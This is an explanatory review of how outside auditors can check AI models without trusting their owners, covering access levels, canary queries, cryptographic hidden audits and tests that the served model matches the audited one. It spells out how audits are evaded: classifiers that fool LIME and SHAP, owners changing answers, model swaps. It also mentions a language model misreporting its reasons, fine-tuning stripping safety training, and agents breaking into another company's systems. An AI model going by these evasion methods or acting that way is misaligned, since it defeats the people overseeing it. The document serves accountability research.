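# What access an auditor needs to check an AI model without relying on its owner's explanations

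## Why the owner's explanation is not enough, and what access can replace it

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system against criteria such as a law, an industry standard or a developer's claim about the system. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare it to car testing in the United States, where manufacturers publish fuel economy figures and a federal agency checks them. The owner of a model is the company or body that controls it and decides, unless the law does, what outsiders may see. The auditor is an outside party who checks a claim about the model without taking the owner's word for it.

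Owners often answer questions about a model by explaining why it gave a particular output. For a model that decides on loans or job applications, the explanation is usually a ranking of the input features (income, debts, age and so on) by how much each contributed to the decision. The most common tools for producing these rankings are LIME and SHAP, according to *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026). Both make many altered copies of one real case, run the copies through the model and record which alterations change the output. By default, SHAP needs about 500 extra runs per explanation and LIME about 5,000.

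In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack and colleagues showed that an owner can exploit this procedure. A model can detect differences between the altered copies and real cases, so it can apply one rule to real applicants and another to the copies. The team built classifiers that discriminated outright, such as by gender on a German credit dataset, and LIME and SHAP attributed the decisions to harmless features. SHAP was harder to fool than LIME but could still be fooled.

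The weakness appeared again when Rawal and colleagues repeated Slack and colleagues' attack on credit-scoring and criminal-justice models in ten experiments. With one exception, LIME and SHAP ranked the sensitive feature as the most important in no more than 5% of explanations, and even then a decoy feature ranked first more often. The team's own method identified the sensitive feature in over 89% of explanations in every experiment. It measures how much knowing a feature helps to predict the output, using real cases and the outputs already on record instead of sending artificial cases to the model. Such a method is useful to an auditor, but only if the recorded outputs are genuine. The experiments also tested it against an attack designed for other tools.

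An owner may not need to rig the model to influence how it is explained. When outsiders can't query a system freely, researchers often train a second model, a stand-in, on its recorded outputs and explain that instead. Rawal and colleagues did this for Amazon's product rankings, following an earlier investigation by the news organisation The Markup. Two stand-ins of the same type, each with an accuracy of 0.69, produced different rankings of the features that mattered. Whoever picks the stand-in therefore has some choice over the explanation, without falsifying anything.

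Language models can describe their own reasons, but these accounts can be wrong too. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro read about two job candidates, Helen, who did badly on maths questions, and John, who did well. Asked who was good at maths, the model answered John. Tests showed that the answer depended on gender, qualifications and the framing of the question, but the model rated the importance of gender and qualifications as zero.

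### Two claims an auditor might check

Consider a lender that uses a model to approve or refuse loans and says that the model treats men and women alike. In fact it favours men. A common measure of such favouritism is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of favourable decisions. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) writes the model as a function h that returns 1 for a favourable decision and 0 otherwise, and the group as A. The gap is then

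P(h(X) = 1 | A = 1) − P(h(X) = 1 | A = 0),

where X is an applicant drawn from the population. If the lender approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 15 percentage points. The number says nothing about why the gap exists, and a small gap does not clear the model. As Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out, a system can pass a simple statistical test for non-discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning.

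A developer's claim that its language model lacks a dangerous ability, such as planning and carrying out a serious cyberattack, is harder to check than the lender's claim. The lender's claim concerns an average, which the auditor can estimate from a sample of applicants, whereas the developer's covers every possible request, including ones no auditor has thought of. A single success refutes the developer's claim, but even after a thousand failures, the next request might work. Casper and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system that the auditor sees only from outside.

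### What is inside a model

A machine-learning model is a calculation, and the constants in it are its weights. During training, a computer runs the calculation on many examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors, so no programmer chooses their values.

Suppose a toy credit model scores applicants by multiplying income by 2 and debt by −2, adding the results, and subtracting 1 if the applicant is a woman. The model's weights are therefore 2, −2 and −1. If income and debt are measured on some convenient scale, a man with an income of 1 and a debt of 0.5 scores 2 − 1 = 1, and a woman with the same finances scores 0. This raw score is a logit, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns into a probability, about 73% for the man and 50% for the woman. If the lender approves everyone above 60%, only the man gets the loan.

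An auditor who sees only the decisions for this pair learns that one applicant was approved and the other refused. The logits also show how far apart the model scored the two applicants, even in pairs where both get the same decision. With the weights, the auditor can see what caused the difference.

Real models are rarely so easy to read. A neural network passes numbers through many layers, each of which applies its own weights to the previous layer's results. These intermediate results, called activations, change with each input, while the weights stay the same. The network may have no single weight that represents gender. The effect of gender may be spread across many weights, or come through other features that correlate with gender in the data.

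A gradient measures how much a chosen output would change for a small change in the input or the weights. In the toy model, the gradient of the score with respect to income is 2. In a deep network, a standard procedure computes the gradients for all inputs together, and an auditor can use them to see which changes would move the output most. Without gradients, an auditor has to try changes one at a time.

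A language model works on the same principle, but it outputs a list of logits, one for each word or piece of a word that could come next. The program turns the logits into probabilities, picks one word or piece, adds it to the text and starts again. Log-probabilities are the logarithms of these probabilities. They can show, for example, that a model which refused a dangerous request came close to starting its answer with "Certainly".

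Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and others can use it to undo that training. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples removed a model's safety training almost entirely. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may therefore still be able to help, so being able to fine-tune the model helps an auditor check the developer's claim.

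### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues sort access by what the auditor can reach. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as output probabilities or selected activations. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, activations and gradients, and lets the auditor fine-tune it. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing the car and also inspecting every component.

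Under hosted white-box access, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box", the auditor runs white-box methods on a model that stays on secure machines and cannot be copied. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: training data, code, documentation, logs, internal test results and staff.

| Access | Techniques it permits |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Standard test sets; attacks written by hand; attacks built on another model and tried on this one; automated search for inputs that cause failures |
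| Grey-box | All of the above; with output probabilities, attacks guided by them |
| Hosted white-box | All of the above; attacks guided by gradients; attacks on activations; study of the model's internal mechanisms; fine-tuning |
| White-box | All of the above; copying the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Review of training methods and data; use of the source code; tests designed to fill gaps in the owner's own |

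An "attack" here is an attempt to make the model fail, which for an auditor is a form of testing. The table comes from a list by Casper and colleagues, in which the hosted and full white-box levels differ only in whether the auditor can copy the weights.

Unlike the other levels of access, outside-the-box access does not require that the auditor be able to query the model. On its own, it cannot establish how a model behaves. Cen and Alur explain that the same training data can produce many different models, depending on the design of the network, the training settings and the starting weights, and that these models can differ in accuracy and fairness. The records can show how the owner did its work and what it knew, and a court may care about both.

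Grey-box access covers a range of levels. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) divides it into steps that start at the model's output and move inward to the logits, then the last layer of activations, and so on back to the first layer. How much each step helps depends on the task.

Writers on auditing use these labels inconsistently. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) notes that some people call access to logits "white-box", although the auditor never sees the weights. Cen and Alur count source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access, but Casper and colleagues do not. An owner who advertises a white-box audit may therefore have given the auditor much less access than the term suggests.

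### How an owner can cheat

An owner who wants a better result than the model deserves can give false answers, hand over something other than the model in use, or withhold or falsify records.

An owner who handles the auditor's queries can return false answers. Goyal and colleagues study the case in which a developer receives one input and reports the model's response to another. The lender could receive an application from a woman and return the decision that the model would give to a man with the same finances, so the auditor would measure no gap between them. Casper and colleagues warn that an owner who knows the test in advance can deceive the auditor more subtly, by changing the model's outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

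Black-box results are reliable only if the real model answers each of the auditor's queries as it would answer a customer's, and a dishonest owner can prevent this. Cen and Alur make the main argument for black-box audits, which is that every auditor should get at least this access because its results concern the actual system and not merely its ingredients. They contrast an AI system with a company's hiring staff, who can hide their real preferences during an audit, and conclude that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Their contrast is sound for a system that nobody has tampered with, but the guarantee does not hold if the owner changes how the model answers the auditor.

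An owner can give the auditor a different model from the one in use, however deep the auditor's access is. The lender could train a second, fairer model, give the auditor its weights and go on deciding loans with the old one. The developer could submit a version of its language model from before the training that gave it the dangerous ability. The auditor's measurements would all be correct, but they would describe the wrong model. Findings can also stop matching the model in use without any dishonesty, because owners keep changing their products. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

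Records are the easiest place for an owner to leave things out. The lender could omit the months when its model refused the most women. The developer could share the internal tests where its model failed to carry out an attack and withhold the one where it succeeded. Some rules allow even honest owners to be selective. New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias, normally on the employer's historical data. Cen and Alur observe that the rules allow some of that data, such as particular periods, to be excluded if the choice is made public.

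A company's internal findings can stay hidden from the public for years, as happened with Facebook's news feed. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to include misinformation and low-quality news. According to Cen and Alur, Facebook detected the problem in 2019, and a whistleblower made it public in 2021.

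### Evidence the auditor produces and evidence the owner supplies

Financial auditors have long worked with companies that may slant the evidence, and their rules rank evidence by its source. In the United States, the ranking appears in *AS 1105*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. The standard treats evidence that the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. Auditors who use information produced by the company must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls meant to ensure them. Asking the company's staff is not enough by itself to support a conclusion about whether a control works. An auditor also cannot make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind.

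The same distinction applies to AI models. An auditor can write a thousand loan applications, submit them to a lender's model and count the approvals, or the lender can send a report that already contains the count. Much of the evidence an AI auditor handles is a mixture of the two. If the lender's staff run the auditor's applications through the model and return the results, the auditor has written the inputs but still relies on the owner for the outputs.

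Deeper access does not by itself make an auditor less reliant on the owner. If the owner exports its model's activations for a thousand prompts and emails the file to the auditor, the auditor has grey-box information that no customer could obtain, but the owner supplied every number in it. An auditor using an ordinary customer account, which the owner cannot tell from other accounts, sees less but has better evidence of what the product does. With full white-box access on its own machine, the auditor can run tests that the owner cannot tamper with, but it still relies on the owner's claim that these weights are the ones behind the product.

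Brundage and colleagues make a similar distinction in a proposed scale of four assurance levels for audits of the most capable AI systems. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on information from the company. The auditor can rule out deception serious enough to change the conclusion only at the highest level. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the top two levels not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. Until that changes, an auditor has to accept some things on trust and should know which ones.

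The owner's terms can also keep an auditor from producing evidence at all. After OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could not query the main model involved.

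## Testing by queries alone when the owner may recognise the test

An auditor who can only send queries can estimate an average over a chosen population and can prove that a failure exists with a single example, such as a working cyberattack plan from the developer's model. The auditor should keep the exact request and repeat it, because a language model's output is partly random and the model may refuse a request on one run and comply on the next.

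To estimate an average, an auditor needs a sample. Suppose the auditor sends a lender's model 400 applications, half from men and half from women, chosen at random from a realistic population of applicants. The model approves 120 of the 200 men (60%) and 96 of the 200 women (48%), a measured gap of 12 percentage points. Another 400 applications would give a somewhat different figure. The 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the gap in the whole population could plausibly be anywhere between 2 and 22 points. With 4,000 applications, the margin shrinks to about 3 points.

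An auditor who distrusts the owner can still trust a bad result, because an owner may want to hide a failure but has little reason to invent one. A good result is reliable only if the answers are, and the owner may have recognised the test and altered them.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose the auditor sends the developer's model 1,000 requests and the model gives dangerous help on none of them. Let p be the share of all requests on which it would give such help. The chance that one random request comes back clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n in a row do is (1 − p)^n. The auditor can look for the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run one time in 20, which is the solution of

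(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For large n the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean requests, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on no more than about 0.3% of requests. If the service handles a million requests a day, that could still mean up to about 3,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, the auditor would need about three million clean requests.

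The bound applies only to the population of requests the auditor sampled from. If the auditor sampled ordinary customers' traffic, the result is weak evidence of how the model responds to people who are trying to misuse it. An attacker who finds one wording that works can use it as often as he likes, however rarely ordinary customers would type it.

The bound also assumes that the auditor receives the model's real answers. If the developer screens the auditor's requests and replaces every dangerous answer with a refusal, the auditor will see 1,000 clean results whatever the true failure rate is.

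Even when the answers are honest, someone has to decide how to treat inconclusive evidence. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and drops it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. Suppose the rules allow a gap of 5 points, and the auditor has the 12-point gap measured from the 400 applications. If the auditor presumes that the lender complies, the lender passes, because a lender with a true gap of exactly 5 points would show a gap of 12 or more in about 8% of such audits, and the usual standard for rejecting the presumption is less than 5%. If the auditor presumes that the lender does not comply, the same evidence falls far short of showing that it does.

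New York City's rules on hiring tools require a "statistically significant" audit without specifying whether the auditor should start by presuming that the employer complies or that it doesn't. As Cen and Alur point out, a significance test can reject a presumption but cannot confirm it, so if the auditor presumes compliance, an employer whose tool is fair could never produce a significant result. Presuming compliance also gives the employer a reason to release as little data as possible, while presuming non-compliance gives it a reason to release more. But shifting the burden of proof to the owner does not prevent cheating, because false answers help to clear the owner just as true ones do.

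### Queries as the minimum

Cen and Alur accept that queries are not always enough, but they want all auditors to have at least black-box access, because it lets them test the actual system. They add that queries expose neither the weights nor the code, which eases the owner's worries about trade secrets. Auditors can also try situations that have not yet arisen, before or after the system's release. They can reuse the same test on different or redesigned models, as long as the form of the inputs and outputs stays the same.

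If the owner falsifies answers, the paper's guarantee that the results match the system's behaviour in practice fails. The paper comes close to conceding this at the end, where it lists manipulation as an open concern and asks how an auditor can be sure that the evidence reflects the deployed system. The auditor therefore needs both black-box access and a way either to keep the owner from recognising the queries or to catch false answers.

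It is hard for an auditor to test a model without the owner noticing. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* observes that regulators usually announce their audits or leave them easy to detect. An owner who gives the auditor a separate account knows exactly which queries to watch. If the auditor repeats an audit with the same queries, the owner can prepare for them. Cen and Alur note that repeating queries also undermines the statistics, even when the owner is honest.

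### Meta and the regulators' searches

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs a public Ad Library where anyone can search the ads on its platforms by keyword. *‘Not findable’* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail, describes internal Meta documents about the library that Reuters reviewed. According to the documents, Meta realised that Japanese regulators were searching the library for scam ads as a simple test of how well the company was fighting them. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. It estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost roughly $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%.

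Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads in the library. They ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. The documents described the aim as making problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". One memo reported fewer than 100 such ads in the last week of the effort and none in its last four days. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the verification rule. Meta added the tactic to a general plan for dealing with regulators in other markets, including the United States, Europe and India.

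Meta denies misleading anyone. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, and that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platforms. He also said users' reports of scams had fallen 50% over the past year.

On this account, Meta did not falsify any search result, because the ads were gone. But regulators could no longer generalise from a few searches to scam ads across the library, because staff had concentrated their cleaning on the terms regulators used. Casper and colleagues had warned of the same problem in AI audits. A regulator could have checked for it by also searching for terms Meta could not predict and comparing the results.

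Meta and regulators still disagree about scam ads. In 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken EU law in how it handled them. The Commission said it had found millions of deceptive ads, which people in the EU had seen billions of times, according to *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI. Meta rejects the findings.

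### How few answers a lender has to change

A lender that handles the auditor's queries can change some of the answers instead of fixing its model. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* calculates how many answers the lender must change to pass an audit that fails any lender whose measured gap exceeds a fixed tolerance.

If the audit includes 200 women, changing the answer for one of them moves the women's approval rate by 1/200, or half a percentage point. In a smaller group, each change moves the rate further, so the lender gets the most from each change by making it in the smaller group. The number of changes, m, must therefore satisfy

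m ≥ (|d| − ε) × n_min,

rounded up to a whole number. Here d is the true gap among the applications in the audit, ε is the tolerance, and n_min is the number of applicants in the smaller group.

In the audit of 400 applications, the true gap is 0.12 and each group has 200 applicants. With a tolerance of 0.05, the lender has to change (0.12 − 0.05) × 200 = 14 answers. It can report 14 of the refused women as approved, which raises the reported number of approved women from 96 to 110, or 55%, and cuts the reported gap to 0.05. If the true gap exceeded the tolerance by 0.01, two changes would be enough.

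A lender can cheat by changing fewer answers when the groups differ in size. In an audit of 360 men and 40 women, it can hide the same 7-point difference by changing three answers. It has to know which applicants are women, but the applications may include the applicant's sex, and if they don't, the lender can often guess it from other details.

The calculation assumes that the owner can change individual answers without changing the model. This is the worst case for the auditor, but it is realistic, since a short program between the model and the auditor could replace the answers. An owner who could change answers only by retraining the model might have to change more answers.

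Cen and Alur suggest that an auditor can learn more from a given number of queries by choosing each one based on earlier answers. But *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that no way of choosing queries beats random sampling if the owner's models can fit any data and the owner can switch after the audit to any model that gives the same answers to the audited queries.

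### Queries with known answers

To catch changed answers, an auditor can include some queries whose true answers it already knows from another source. Such queries are called canaries. If the auditor knows that the model refused a particular woman, and the lender reports that it approved her, the auditor has caught the lender in a false answer. The chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k,

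where n is the number of queries in the audit, m is the number of answers the owner changes, k is the number of canaries, and q is the probability that the owner cannot tell a given canary from the other queries. The fraction m/n is the chance that the owner changes the answer to any one query. Multiplying it by q allows for canaries that the owner recognises and answers truthfully. The expression in brackets is then the chance that a single canary reveals nothing, and raising it to the power k gives the chance that none of them reveals anything.

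With 20 canaries that the lender cannot recognise (q = 1), the auditor has about a 10% chance of catching at least one changed answer if the lender changes two of 400, and a 51% chance if it changes 14. If the lender recognises half of the canaries, the chance with 14 changes falls to about 30%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 85 unrecognisable canaries. To have the same chance with only two changes, the auditor would need to know the true answers to more than 300 of the 400 queries, which would make most of the lender's answers unnecessary.

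Good canaries are hard to find. The paper suggests asking crowdworkers for the answers or querying the owner's public service. Crowdworkers can judge whether a post is hateful but don't know how a particular model classified it, and an inaccurate model will often disagree with them even when its owner isn't cheating. In the paper's experiments, the classifiers trained on criminal-justice data were right only about two-thirds of the time.

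The auditor needs to know what the lender's model decided. The auditor could collect decision letters from past applicants, though the lender holds the same files and might recognise the names. Alternatively, the auditor could submit the same applications as an ordinary customer and compare the answers.

### Hiding the audit among other queries

If the owner doesn't know which answers the auditor will use, it can't concentrate its changes on them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* proposes a protocol based on this idea, called R²esPIR. It relies on private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching an entry from someone else's database without revealing which entry. The protocol works as follows:

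1. The auditor and the owner agree on a large set of inputs, the candidate set. Either side can propose it, and the other can ask for additions or deletions.
2. The owner runs its model on every input in the candidate set and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the contents of the table without revealing them.
3. The auditor secretly picks a random part of the candidate set, includes a few canaries, and fetches the answers by private information retrieval.
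4. The auditor checks a cryptographic proof that the answers came from the committed table. It then computes the gap and passes or fails the owner.

The retrieval uses a kind of encryption that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Suppose the table holds four answers, 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the auditor wants the fourth. The auditor encrypts the list 0, 0, 0, 1 and sends it to the owner, who has no key and cannot tell the encrypted 1 from the encrypted 0s. The owner multiplies each answer by the encrypted number in the same position and adds the products. The sum is an encrypted 1, which only the auditor can decrypt. Because the owner's calculation uses every answer, it does not reveal which one the auditor wanted.

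The lender now has to make the whole candidate set look fair. Suppose the set contains 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with the same 12-point gap, and the auditor secretly picks 200 of each. To reduce the gap in the full set to 5 points, the lender has to change 70 answers instead of 14. It still has only about a 50% chance of passing, because about half of random samples from that set will have a gap above 5 points. If it changes 120 answers, the gap in the full set disappears, and the lender passes about three times in four.

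An honest lender with no gap would do no better. The hidden set stops the lender from guaranteeing that it will pass, but an audit of 400 applications is too small to enforce a 5-point tolerance fairly.

The paper's main theorem gives a number of changes that is enough for the owner to pass with probability at least 1 − δ:

(|d_C| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min.

Here d_C is the true gap in the candidate set, N_min is the size of the smaller group in that set, and n_min is the size of the smaller group in the audit. The square root is a safety margin against an unlucky sample. The theorem shows that this many changes are enough to cheat, but an owner might get through with fewer. The paper nevertheless presents the result as a lower bound on the effort of cheating.

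The theorem may give no usable number for small audits. In the lender's case, a 95% chance of passing calls for a safety margin of about 0.21. The gap would have to be that far below the tolerance of 0.05, which is impossible because a gap cannot be negative.

Detection also improves less than the number of changes suggests, because it depends on the share of answers the lender changes. Changing 70 answers out of 2,000 alters 3.5% of them, the same share as changing 14 out of 400. The share rises only if the lender overcorrects to guard against an unlucky sample. If it changes 120 of the 2,000 answers, the share is 6%, and 20 unrecognisable canaries catch the lender about 71% of the time instead of 51%. Luck matters less in a larger audit, so the lender has less reason to overcorrect and this gain in detection shrinks.

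### How the protocol performed

The team tested the protocol on three public datasets, covering credit card customers, criminal defendants and social media posts labelled for hate speech. It trained a standard classifier on each and measured the gap for one or more attributes. It then assumed that the owner wanted to hide half of that gap and that the auditor would sample half of the candidate set. The team calculated the number of changes from its formulas, without having anyone act as a cheating owner, and put the results into the formula for canaries. The figures below are for 50 canaries and correspond to q = 0.8.

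| Data and attribute | True gap | Changes needed, ordinary audit | Changes needed, hidden audit | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, gender | 0.028 | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit cards, education | 0.044 | 27 | 107 | 15% | 27% |
| Credit cards, marriage | 0.009 | 14 | 56 | 8% | 15% |
| Credit cards, age | 0.027 | 34 | 134 | 18% | 33% |
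| Criminal justice, gender | 0.148 | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Criminal justice, race | 0.164 | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech, language | 0.008 | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The auditor catches the owner most often where the gap is largest. In the hate-speech data, the gap is under one point and the smaller group makes up about 8% of the candidate set, so the auditor almost never catches the owner, even with 50 canaries.

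Hiding the audit roughly doubles the chance of detection in most rows, but this depends on how the team set up the test. In all seven cases, the owner changes enough answers in the hidden audit to remove the whole gap, within rounding, but only enough to remove half of it in the ordinary audit. Removing the whole gap means changing twice the share of answers, which accounts for the higher detection rates. If the tolerance were close to zero, the owner would have to remove nearly the whole gap in either kind of audit, so hiding the audit would add little to the owner's risk of detection.

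The cryptography adds little overhead. A table of 128 kibibytes can hold about a million yes-or-no answers at one bit each. Once the owner has prepared the table, fetching an answer takes about a millisecond and 8 kibibytes of traffic. Fetching one from an 8-gibibyte table takes under four seconds.

The owner also has to run its model on every candidate. This takes little computation for a credit model, but it could take a lot for a large language model that writes long answers. The owner could instead run the model on encrypted queries, without seeing any of the questions, and the two sides would need no candidate set. That takes far more computation and often requires changes to the model.

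### What the protocol leaves open

The protocol requires a regulator with the power to make the owner take part. The candidate set also has to resemble the owner's real applicants, because otherwise a lender can treat people fairly within the set and unfairly outside it. The team recommends sampling the two groups in balanced numbers so that both are well represented. It also suggests having the owner commit to its answers for the smaller group first. The owner could then change only its answers for the larger group, where each change moves the gap less.

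The same approach works for other fairness measures, such as comparing approval rates only among applicants who would have repaid. Fewer applicants count towards that measure, so an owner may need even fewer changes to hide a gap.

The commitment fixes the answers but does not show which model produced them. A lender could fill the whole table using a second, fairer model that it never uses on customers. All the cryptographic checks would still pass, and only a canary could reveal the substitution.

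The protocol is of little use against the developer who says that its model cannot carry out a cyberattack. The lender has to shift an average, which may take many false answers, but the developer needs to replace only the answers in which the model succeeded. Because the developer sees the whole candidate set, it can find and replace them all. To expose this, a canary would have to be a request on which the auditor already knows the model succeeds, and that knowledge would be enough to refute the claim without the protocol.

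## Confirming that the audited model is the one in use

One model name can refer to three different things: the interface the owner sets up for the audit, the weights the owner hands over, and the service customers use. These can behave differently even if the owner trained only one model. The service may have a filter that blocks some requests, or a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before each user's request. The owner may have compressed the weights by storing each one with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run. The owner may also have updated the model since the audit without changing its name.

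Differences between the audited system and the one in use can make a correct finding useless. If the developer puts a strict filter on the audit interface only, the auditor sees refusals that customers would not get. If the lender's public service runs a later version of the model, the gap the auditor measured on the older weights may have grown or disappeared.

Owners can also be wrong about what they are serving. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) recounts that a bug in Anthropic's service went unnoticed for weeks. The bug kept the model from choosing the most likely next word, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. The weights were fine, so an audit of them would have missed the problem.

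### Comparing the audit interface with the public service

An auditor who has only the audit interface cannot tell whether its answers come from the real model. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove this for an owner who knows the queries and the fairness measure. Such an owner can return the real model's answers if they pass the audit, and otherwise return the answers of another model that passes. A fair model could have given exactly those answers, so the auditor cannot detect the switch, even with more queries to the same interface. Canary queries avoid this problem only because the auditor learned their answers from another source.

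An auditor can compare the answers from the audit interface with those from the public service. This is simplest when both accept the same inputs and the model always gives the same answer to the same input, because the auditor can then send each input to both and look for differences. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers compared TikTok's official data interface with what users saw and found significant discrepancies. A discrepancy shows that results from one interface do not hold for the other, though it does not show intent.

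Often the inputs do not match. Suppose the lender's audit interface has a field for the applicant's sex and the public application form doesn't. To pair the two sets of answers, the auditor has to guess sex from first names, and some wrong guesses will look like false answers. If p is the share of pairs that the auditor matches correctly and γ is the share of answers that the owner changed, the expected share of mismatches is

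γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p).

The first term covers changed answers that the auditor matched correctly, and the second covers honest answers that it matched wrongly. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues use a simple rule based on the last letter of the name, which is right for 94.2% of the people in their data. An honest lender would therefore produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons, and 13 or more would be unusual enough to count as evidence of cheating.

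A lender who changes 14 of 400 answers, as in the earlier example, would produce about 11 mismatches on average and reach 13 only about a third of the time. With 340 comparisons, the auditor's chance of catching the lender rises to roughly 70%. If the matching were perfect, a single mismatch would be enough to catch the lender, and the auditor would have about a 99% chance of finding one in 127 comparisons.

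The team tested the method in a simulation with US census data. Its model predicted who earned more than $50,000, and it gave women a favourable answer only 24% as often as it gave men one. To raise that figure to 80%, a threshold used in US employment law, the simulated owner had to change about 32% of the women's unfavourable answers. An auditor with a budget of 750 queries caught this owner 70% of the time by using 127 of them for comparisons, and every time by using about 340. Using more queries for comparisons leaves fewer for measuring the gap between women and men.

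The auditor has to measure the error rate of its matching without the owner's help. Suppose the lender persuades the auditor that the name rule is wrong 9% of the time instead of 6%. The auditor would then expect about 11 mismatches from an honest lender, the same number the cheating lender produces. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an owner who controls the error rate figure can always hide the changes it makes, and they recommend getting the figure from sources such as a national census instead.

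The method also assumes that the auditor gets the same public service as everyone else. Meta's cleaning of its Ad Library shows how an owner can make this assumption false. An auditor can be harder to single out by using many ordinary accounts and behaving as customers do.

### Testing whether two interfaces serve the same language model

Comparing individual answers cannot confirm that two language models are the same, because one model can answer the same question in many ways. Turning off the randomness does not solve this. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several commercial services, with the models set to always choose the most likely next word. The answers never exactly matched those from copies of the same models on the team's own machines. Asking a model for its name is also unreliable, because a system prompt can change the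 name it gives.

Statistical tests compare many answers instead. Researchers developed most of them to check companies that resell access to someone else's model, but an auditor can use them to compare an owner's audit interface with its public service.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to both interfaces many times. They then take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which the two texts agree. The test statistic is

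(average agreement within A) + (average agreement within B) − 2 × (average agreement between A and B).

If two answers from the same interface agree at 12 positions on average, and two answers from different interfaces agree at 8, the statistic is 12 + 12 − (2 × 8) = 8. If both interfaces serve the same model, the statistic should be close to zero. To see how large it can get by chance, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two interfaces and recalculate it.

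With 25 prompts and 10 answers to each, the test detected compressed models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) in a median of 77.4% of trials. It detected the mildest compression much less often. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It easily detected swaps between unrelated models but missed about a quarter of swaps between some closely related Llama models.

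In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 commercial interfaces to Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Some differed as much as another model would. Each audit cost less than $1.

The test works less well against an owner who tries to evade it. Cai and colleagues found that it detected fewer than 20% of compressed versions of the smaller models they tried. On larger models, it did no better than chance when the owner sent only a fifth of the requests to the compressed version. An owner who recognises the test prompts can also send just those to the genuine model.

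*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test meant to be harder for a service to recognise. The auditor sends each prompt only once and uses prompts that look like ordinary users' requests. For each prompt, the auditor also generates many answers on its own copy of the claimed model, scores all the answers by how predictable their words are to that copy, and notes where the service's answer ranks. If the service runs the same model, its answers should be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The test caught mixtures of genuine and compressed models more often than Gao and colleagues' test did. But it requires the real weights, so an auditor with only query access cannot use it on a proprietary model.

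Newer tests are cheaper. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the auditor asks a model to pick from a short list, such as a set of numbers or colours. Models have stable preferences in such choices, and these differ from model to model. The auditor asks five of these questions 50 times each and compares the answer counts with those from 1,000 stored answers per question, collected from a trusted interface. The researchers tried every swap among 16 recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For the four models whose costs they analysed, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048 per audit.

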